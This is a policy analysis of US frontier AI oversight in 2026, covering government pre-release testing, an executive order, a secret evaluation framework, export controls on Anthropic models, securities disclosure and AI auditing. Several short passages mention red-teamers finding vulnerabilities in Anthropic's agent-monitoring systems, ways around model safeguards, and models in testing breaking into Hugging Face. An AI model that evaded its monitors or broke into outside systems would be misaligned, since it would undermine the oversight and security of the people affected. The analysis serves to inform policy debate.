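### Testing by agreement

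Government testing continued after the 2023 order ended. Under Biden, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the arrangement. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models (Fortune, 2026).

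The government already had a way to examine unreleased models with little risk to anyone's privacy, but it depended on the companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

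### Executive Order 14409

That order came after the alarm over Mythos Preview. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House pulled an earlier draft on May 21, reportedly because Trump feared it would hold back American companies against Chinese models. The draft would have asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), reduced this to 30 days.

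Most of the order is about defending government networks. Its third section deals with frontier models and sets out a process in four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, works with other agencies on a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
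2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, which partners received on April 7, the government's access could have begun on March 8. By then, Anthropic's staff would already have been using the model widely for 12 days.

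The order covers models based on what they can do, whereas the 2023 order and California's law use the size of the training run. A capability test is closer to what governments want to know, but harder to apply. Officials have to examine a model before they can say whether it is covered, and developers can't check for themselves because the threshold is classified. The test is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or could automate much of AI research, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

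The order gives no agency the power to demand access to an unreleased model, and the NSA cannot test a model without access. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part of the process, which is right in the sense that they have no say in how the NSA designs its tests or where it sets the threshold.

The order also rules out licensing, but only under its third section, which says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. A company that faced a license requirement under another law therefore could not use the order as a defense.

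### A framework that the public cannot read

The order gave agencies until August 1 to work out the details in a framework. The White House met the deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but they did not publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

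Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, who described it to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Those logs are the only personal data the reported terms involve. Several officials take part in the review rather than a single agency. Officials also encouraged companies to share models close to release rather than early versions.

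That last preference makes the product test more accurate, but the government learns least about the period when only the developer has the model. Excluding open models leaves a different gap. The government can test a model without asking the developer once its weights are published, but by then attackers have it too, and nobody can recall it.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an adversary would learn which attacks worry the agency. The order therefore classifies the benchmarking process, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Yet officials could publish the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the rules for choosing partners and any way to contest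 a decision without helping an attacker much.

Because of those omissions, companies outside the meetings, researchers and allied governments have to guess how the process works, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, treats the secrecy as a commercial benefit to the largest firms because developers that helped shape the draft can plan their releases around it. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The public also can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was never tested.

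The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on September 10. Days later the government gave the group 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two participants in the discussion. The White House had still not published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers. No release has been reported since.

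### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. BIS uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

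While the letter was still secret, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* guessed that it rested on powers over weapons of mass destruction. The letter cited other powers, which the trade site Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, identifies as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging and foundational technologies and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation on exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. The regulation fits the stated reason for the controls. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relayed a Reuters report that the concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about methods for getting around the models'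 safeguards, and that these flaws were minor and common to other models.

According to Just Security, this type of letter was not new, since BIS has often used it to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world. To serve only Americans, Anthropic would have had to determine each user's nationality, which an email address and a credit card do not reveal. It shut off both models for everyone instead. No official had asked for customer records, but a permanent rule of this kind would have pushed the company toward checking identity documents.

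The company also could not easily refuse. A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

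The government first eased the restrictions in late June, when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations and to foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter granting this permission recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A letter of June 30 then removed the license requirement for both models after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

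OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during those weeks. On June 26, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration gave its approval on July 8, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day, after a 13-day delay.

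### Had voluntary testing become licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the government's steps together created such a system, though it concedes that no single step did. According to the article, the government set secret standards, influenced who got models early and decided when companies could release them, and OpenAI agreed to a limited preview because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one on unanswered questions, so they are not independent assessments. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the June order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

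In a licensing system, a developer faces a penalty if it releases a model without permission. Anthropic was in that position for 18 days with respect to foreign users, and the government used the word "license" in its letters. OpenAI received a request, and no known order prevented it from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. The timing supports Conner's explanation, but OpenAI might have agreed even without the example of Anthropic, since it wanted government business and had cooperated on testing for two years.

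Both episodes came before the August framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works. Open models fall outside it, and companies with less advanced systems probably do too. The best evidence would be a developer of a covered model declining the review and releasing the model anyway, but no such refusal has become public. If the government did not respond to such a release, that would show the scheme is voluntary in practice as well as formally. Another letter from Lutnick would confirm the critics' case.

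The administration can clearly require a license for a chosen model at short notice, and developers now plan with that in mind. In some ways this is harder on them than a licensing law would be, because a statute would normally set the standard a company had to meet, a time limit for decisions and a route for appeal. Without such rules, officials can treat competitors differently and outsiders cannot easily tell why. This matters more because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. No published rule would prevent this. In the same article, the Center accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress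 to provide the power, along with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

The administration has shown little interest in new legislation. In September, it got six companies to commit jointly to internal controls and independent audits. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was focusing in October on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly. Current law includes the export powers that Lutnick used in June.

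### Proposals to make testing mandatory

Two companies that would face government testing have proposed their own plans. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The difference matters most for catastrophic risks, because publicity and lawsuits may discipline a company that releases a faulty product but would come too late if a model helped someone start an epidemic.

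Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories, giving the government power to stop risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. These measures would apply during internal deployment, which pre-release testing can miss entirely.

Anthropic had been privately circulating a more cautious bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Requiring the government to go to court would protect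 companies from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But an agency would have to prove that a model it might have had for only a few weeks was imminently dangerous, and a failed test rarely proves that. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that had criticized SB 53 as too weak for a federal standard, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, presents this as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's part in that work. A pre-release test examines one finished model, while reports on AI's role in research could warn officials that the next one will arrive sooner than they expect. But it is hard to decide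 what companies should report. A company can count how much of its code AI writes, but that number may rise a great deal while research speeds up only a little. Khan (2026) analyzes OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and notes that there is no agreed way to measure how much AI is accelerating its own development. Congress could still require companies to report basic facts about such use, as long as officials did not mistake them for a measure of progress.

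### Capacity, capture and delay

Khan mainly argues that the test in OpenAI's plan would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to run it. Suppose five developers each release four covered models a year and a full evaluation takes one team 30 days. A single team could evaluate 12 of the 20 models, and OpenAI's deadline rule could allow the other eight to be released unevaluated. Two teams could evaluate 24 models a year, but they would still fall behind if several companies released models in the same month, as competitors often do. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension rather than automatic permission to release the model.

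Money alone would not fix this. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and running the tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model. Hiring specialists is harder, because CAISI, like Cal OES, has to compete with the companies for them. The agency also needs classified computers and staff with security clearances to use what other agencies know about weapons and cyberattacks. The June order brought in the NSA's expertise but provided no new funds, and the Congressional Research Service observes that it left the resources for testing unclear.

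The shortage of experts also makes regulatory capture more likely, where an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers and rely partly on their measurements. Khan argues that whoever designs the tests decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own standards. She recommends publishing the methods, validating them independently and giving the public agency the final say. She also suggests that government staff could test the models themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers and auditors paid by a company have a conflict of interest. Jake Taylor, who helped create CAISI and now runs an AI company, makes a related case for public, standardized tests in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026).

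Smaller companies have a different worry about capture, which is that official reviews will turn the leading closed models into "government-approved" products and make customers wary of the rest, according to Fortune (2026). Mandatory tests could make this worse by imposing a large fixed cost just as a small company reaches the frontier. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The accusation is plausible, because the leading laboratories can afford to comply with rules that would burden a new rival. But testing is still justified, because the voluntary framework already favors the same companies, which helped write it in private. Testing only the most capable models, at the government's expense, would remove much of the burden on newcomers.

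Trump reportedly withdrew the first draft of the June order because of objections that it would delay releases. AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months gives a rough sense of how much a delay matters. At that pace, the length grows about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A company that waited 90 days could therefore lose much of its lead to a foreign competitor that did not wait. Delay can also hurt security, because defenders can't use a model to repair software while officials are holding it. The order partly addresses this by letting trusted partners have a model before the public, but only after the government's 30 days. A review also puts sensitive details of several companies' models in government systems, which makes those systems a more attractive target for spies.

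Congress could also do harm by overriding state laws before their federal replacement is ready. OpenAI's plan would replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal system. A ban on state rules can take effect the day a bill passes, but Khan expects the tests, definitions and trained assessors to take years. California could lose SB 53, which already requires reports and imposes penalties, before CAISI can evaluate the models it is supposed to cover.

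## Disclosure to investors as a model for reporting AI capabilities

Congress has long required companies that sell shares to the public to report on their business and its risks. Some researchers want to build AI reporting on this system because it already has a regulator, standard forms and heavy penalties for misleading statements. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was a good test of the idea, because the company disclosed in the offering documents that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy.

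### How securities disclosure works

A company that offers shares to the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish a prospectus, usually as part of Form S-1. It then files an annual report on Form 10-K, shorter reports during the year, and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain major events, such as a bankruptcy. An outside auditor checks its annual figures, and its accounts follow common standards so that investors can compare its revenue with another company's.

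Whether a company must disclose a fact to investors depends largely on materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. The Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC v. Northway* (1976) and added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. A 5% chance of losing half the business may therefore be material, while a 50% chance of losing one small customer probably isn't.

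The SEC reviews a prospectus but doesn't vouch for its accuracy, so the system relies on liability. If a prospectus contains a material misstatement or leaves out a required fact, the company must compensate buyers who lose money as a result, even if the mistake was innocent. For most later statements, investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Willful violations can be crimes, and the SEC can revoke the registration of a company that stops filing.

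Investors can claim very large sums over a misstatement. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If the prospectus had contained a misstatement whose correction cut the share price by 5%, buyers could have claimed about $4.1 billion, roughly 4,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But they could claim only for a fall in the share price, so hiding a danger that investors didn't care about would have cost the company little under this law. Companies also risk less by staying silent than by lying, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission. Another rule therefore has to require the company to disclose the fact.

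### Accounting standards as a pattern for AI

Before the crash of 1929, companies could largely choose how to present their finances. Afterwards, as O'Reilly recounts in *One Year Later* (2025), a private body called the American Institute of Accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles". The principles standardized methods that businesses had developed over centuries to understand and control their own finances. Congress then passed laws in 1933 and 1934 requiring truthful, regular reports in a standard format, but left the details to accountants. The profession refined the standards for decades, and since 1973 a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written them with the SEC's recognition.

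Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, sees this as a model for AI. He thinks regulators should start with the measurements and controls that developers already use, require companies to report them consistently, and let practitioners turn the best ones into standards. Regulators working alone might choose measures that sound plausible but don't work. Outside the SEC, banks also began to ask for standardized accounts before lending, and buyers asked for them before acquiring a company. O'Reilly hopes investors and customers will examine AI reports in the same way, which would provide more oversight than a single agency could.

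The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly runs with the economist Ilan Strauss, began by trying to devise a standard language for such a new technology but "didn't get very far initially," according to a foreword to the reposted essay. It turned instead to the logs and monitoring dashboards that companies already keep, which regulators could use as a starting point. The history of accounting may be less encouraging than it looks, since accountants had centuries of practice to standardize and frontier developers have had only a few years.

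### The proposal by Strauss and O'Reilly

Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, avoid part of this difficulty by asking companies to report what AI does to their business. They model their plan on a 2023 SEC rule that requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents and describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The plan has five parts:

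1. The SEC would issue guidance on which AI activities and risks are material, with examples such as a major outage or the loss of another company's model on which a product depends.
2. Form 8-K would have a separate item for AI incidents. A lender would use it, for instance, if a faulty model mispriced its loans badly enough to affect its results.
3. The annual report would have a standing section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests it and which suppliers it relies on. Machine-readable labels would make the answers easier to compare.
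4. The SEC would bring cases against companies that make false claims about AI.
5. Large private companies would have to report too. Since the JOBS Act of 2012, a company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before it must register, compared with 500 previously, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one. The SEC would count the investors behind such vehicles and cap private fundraising, perhaps at $1 billion over a company's lifetime.

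Under the second part, companies would have to report a change to a model only if the change meaningfully affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Strauss and colleagues prefer this test to technical thresholds, which they consider arbitrary, because courts, investors and company boards already know how to judge business effects. The preference also reflects the argument by Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, that the risks companies should disclose come from competition for markets, "not rogue models". They point to social media, which began as a way to connect people and later aimed to hold their attention.

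If most harm comes from commercial pressure, reports on business effects should reveal much of it. They would be less useful for the cases that have worried governments in 2026. Mythos Preview had no paying customers during its 42 days of internal use and caused no reported outage, so the new 8-K item would probably not have required a report. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing and not yet on sale. If companies report only after a material effect, governments lose most of the time they would have had to prepare.

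### What companies report about AI

To find out what companies already disclose, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. They sorted the filings by form item and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships, licensing and financial results, and that safety rarely came up. They then had a small language model, GPT-5 nano, label the tone of each filing that contained enough text. It labeled 4,952 filings (two-thirds) positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral.

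The study is better evidence of how companies talk about AI than of what they conceal. Tone is a poor guide to whether a filing discusses a risk, and the brief doesn't mention checking the labels against human readers' judgments. About 400 filings have no label. An earlier version, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), said the researchers had not yet done a full textual analysis. They also had no independent list of AI incidents to compare with the filings, so they couldn't tell whether companies had left out material failures or had few to report. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, so they were outside the sample, while Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet accounted for less than 1% of the filings.

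### False claims about AI

Securities law has been used more against companies that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges of making false claims about their use of AI. A year later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers were doing so by hand. Anti-fraud law can therefore apply to a company that has never listed its shares.

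Investors also sue over such claims. Strauss and colleagues cite seven securities class actions over AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. They call this rise nearly exponential, but two full years and part of a third are weak evidence of an exponential trend.

A frontier developer might instead have an incentive to play down what its model can do so that regulators leave it alone. Such a false statement could also be securities fraud if it misled investors about the company's legal risks. This fraud would be harder to prove, because a misleadingly low test score can be literally true.

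### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The public first saw a version on October 26, almost five months later. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its section on risks to investors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering documents. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing played down the danger despite its length, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly.

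Most of these warnings were familiar, but one paragraph contained new information. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. One way to meet it is for capabilities to advance as far in one year as they otherwise would in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects such a pace.

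*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it added that it had already failed to identify one in time. The amendment also said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, as *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

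Liability may help explain these edits. A federal appeals court ruled against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 on the principle that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A company that knew it had missed an acceleration would therefore have been unwise to say only that it might miss one. The SEC may also have asked for changes. It normally publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so any such request may become public later.

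The public seems to have first learned from the filing that Anthropic considered the threshold met. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone could read the prospectus, but they had to know to look in the risk section. Investors also got the admission about the past and a figure that the October version had left blank. According to Rijo, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and related infrastructure. That gives governments useful evidence of the company's plans, though it doesn't show how much of the compute will go to training.

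Anthropic had already published a redacted risk report in August that put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR had released its own assessment on November 5. The filing left out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when, so outsiders could not check its determination. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, said that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers a trend, but somebody who read only the system card would have missed the more important determination.

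Buyers don't seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contained the announcement, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Eight days later Anthropic priced the shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Many things affect a share price, but some investors may have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan.

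The timing also helped the public, because Anthropic was updating a prospectus for which it would be liable and so had a strong reason to keep the paragraph current. Now that its shares are listed, it must report certain events on Form 8-K, but no item on the form specifically covers a safety threshold. If it made a similar determination in mid-December 2026, it might not have to disclose it until its annual report, which could come as late as the end of March. The AI-incident item that Strauss and colleagues propose might not require earlier disclosure, because a forecast of faster research is not yet an effect on the business.

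### Capability has no agreed unit

An accountant can trace revenue to payments, and a dollar from one product equals a dollar from another. Test scores can't be added together in this way, and they depend on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic's threshold is also hard to apply because it compares actual progress with what progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Suppose a measure of capability rises 30 points in a year. If it would have risen 16 points without AI's help, progress was 1.9 times as fast and the company is below the threshold. If it would have risen 14 points, progress was 2.1 times as fast and the company is above it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the August report, so this uncertainty mattered in practice.

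Financial accounts rely on conventions too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to notes that the company had to revalue as its shares became more valuable. Investors can make sense of such figures because the rules specify how to calculate them and companies have to explain them. AI developers could similarly publish each score with the token budget, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, which would make results easier to compare even without a single unit of capability.

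But standards for AI tests would have to change much faster than accounting standards, and companies can currently rewrite their own. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its safety policy between late April and early July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes. When a company changes an accounting method, it normally has to recalculate earlier years' results so that readers can compare them. No similar rule covers safety policies, although Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing its changes.

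### Harm to the public and losses to investors

The materiality standard is meant to protect investors, who may be barely affected by a danger to everyone else. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion learns of a 2% chance that its model will contribute to an attack causing $50 billion in damage, and that it would have to pay a tenth of that. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion. The expected cost to the developer is $100 million, which is less than 0.01% of its value but would be 10% of the value of a developer worth $1 billion. If courts looked only at these figures, the smaller developer would have to disclose the danger, but the larger one might not.

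Courts don't apply the test so mechanically, and a disaster would also bring new regulation and drive away customers. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The materiality test can therefore bring catastrophic risks into a filing, but it treats them as business risks.

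In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects to this. He says the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills, and he proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about costs to others. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' profits with the interests of people its conduct affects, and to report periodically on how it has done so. But it only has to send that report to stockholders, and only those with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance. A public statement would need its own legal duty and somebody other than shareholders to enforce it.

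Shareholders may not be able to impose much discipline either. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general voting power, and a separate trust can elect most of the directors. Ordinary investors can sell their shares or go to court, but they can't outvote the founders on how much risk to take.

### Secrecy, private companies and users' data

Securities filings are public, so they shouldn't contain details that could help an attacker. The 2023 cyber rule partly addresses this by letting companies omit technical details that would impede their response to an incident. They may also delay a report if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. An AI item could have the same exceptions. These would keep a method for breaking encryption out of public filings, but they would leave investors with little information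 about the most dangerous capabilities, which are better reported confidentially to a government agency.

The complaint that private companies escape investor disclosure rules has weakened since Strauss and colleagues made it in 2025. Anthropic has listed its shares, as has SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. OpenAI also filed for an offering in June, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). But these companies chose to sell shares because they wanted capital, and a developer with wealthy backers could still stay private. Listing also doesn't guarantee detailed disclosure, because a serious problem with one AI model may be too small to matter to the results of a company as large as Alphabet or Microsoft.

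These documents describe customers mostly in totals and contain hardly any data about ordinary people, but new reporting duties could still affect users. The Social Science Research Council suggests that companies watch for sudden rises in harmful outputs, successful attempts to get around safeguards and exposure to self-harm material, and consider filing an 8-K when a rise occurs. It says companies already track such figures. A company has to classify what people write to its chatbot to produce these figures, so a duty to report them accurately could give it a reason to examine more conversations.

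## Outside auditors and METR's review of Anthropic

Investors can rely on a listed company's accounts partly because an outside firm has checked the figures against contracts and bank records that the public never sees. In a capability audit, an outside examiner would similarly compare an AI developer's claims about its models with non-public evidence, such as internal test results, and publish a conclusion. The auditor would also examine how the company runs, which CAISI's pre-release model tests do not cover.

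Outsiders can also find problems that the company doesn't know about. In March 2026, a staff member of the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with similar results. A law requiring both companies to report everything they knew would not have revealed these weaknesses.

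### How accounting changed after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both kinds of work if it challenged Enron's executives. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents as authorities began investigating.

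Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made a committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required audit firms to replace the partner in charge after five years. Chief executives must personally certify the accounts. Companies must also report on their internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud, and at larger companies the auditor checks that report.

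The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor examined and why it was satisfied. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

Companies still pay their own auditors, and the problem remains. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Inspectors needed access to the auditors' working papers to find these failures.

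### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for bringing such audits to AI. They want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can do harm without leaving the company that built it. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

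Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the plan grades them by "AI Assurance Level", or AAL:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor mostly studies a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and it covers risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
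- AAL-3 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and cover the full range of relevant systems and procedures. It isn't yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Suppose a company says it has no model stronger than the one it sells. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the public model and note what the company says about any others. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare that claim with records of how the company divided its compute among projects, and question the staff who ran them. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that the company could not have hidden a large training run, which would require an independent account of how its chips had been used.

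Depending on the level, auditors might need to see a model's internal workings, the training process, compute allocation and the records of safety decisions. Companies worry that trade secrets will leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarize material that the company won't share directly, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, which would be hard if the company had built the system. The worry about leaks is reasonable, because every auditor with inside access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

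Under the plan, each audit finding would also state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold, for example because the company has changed the model.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

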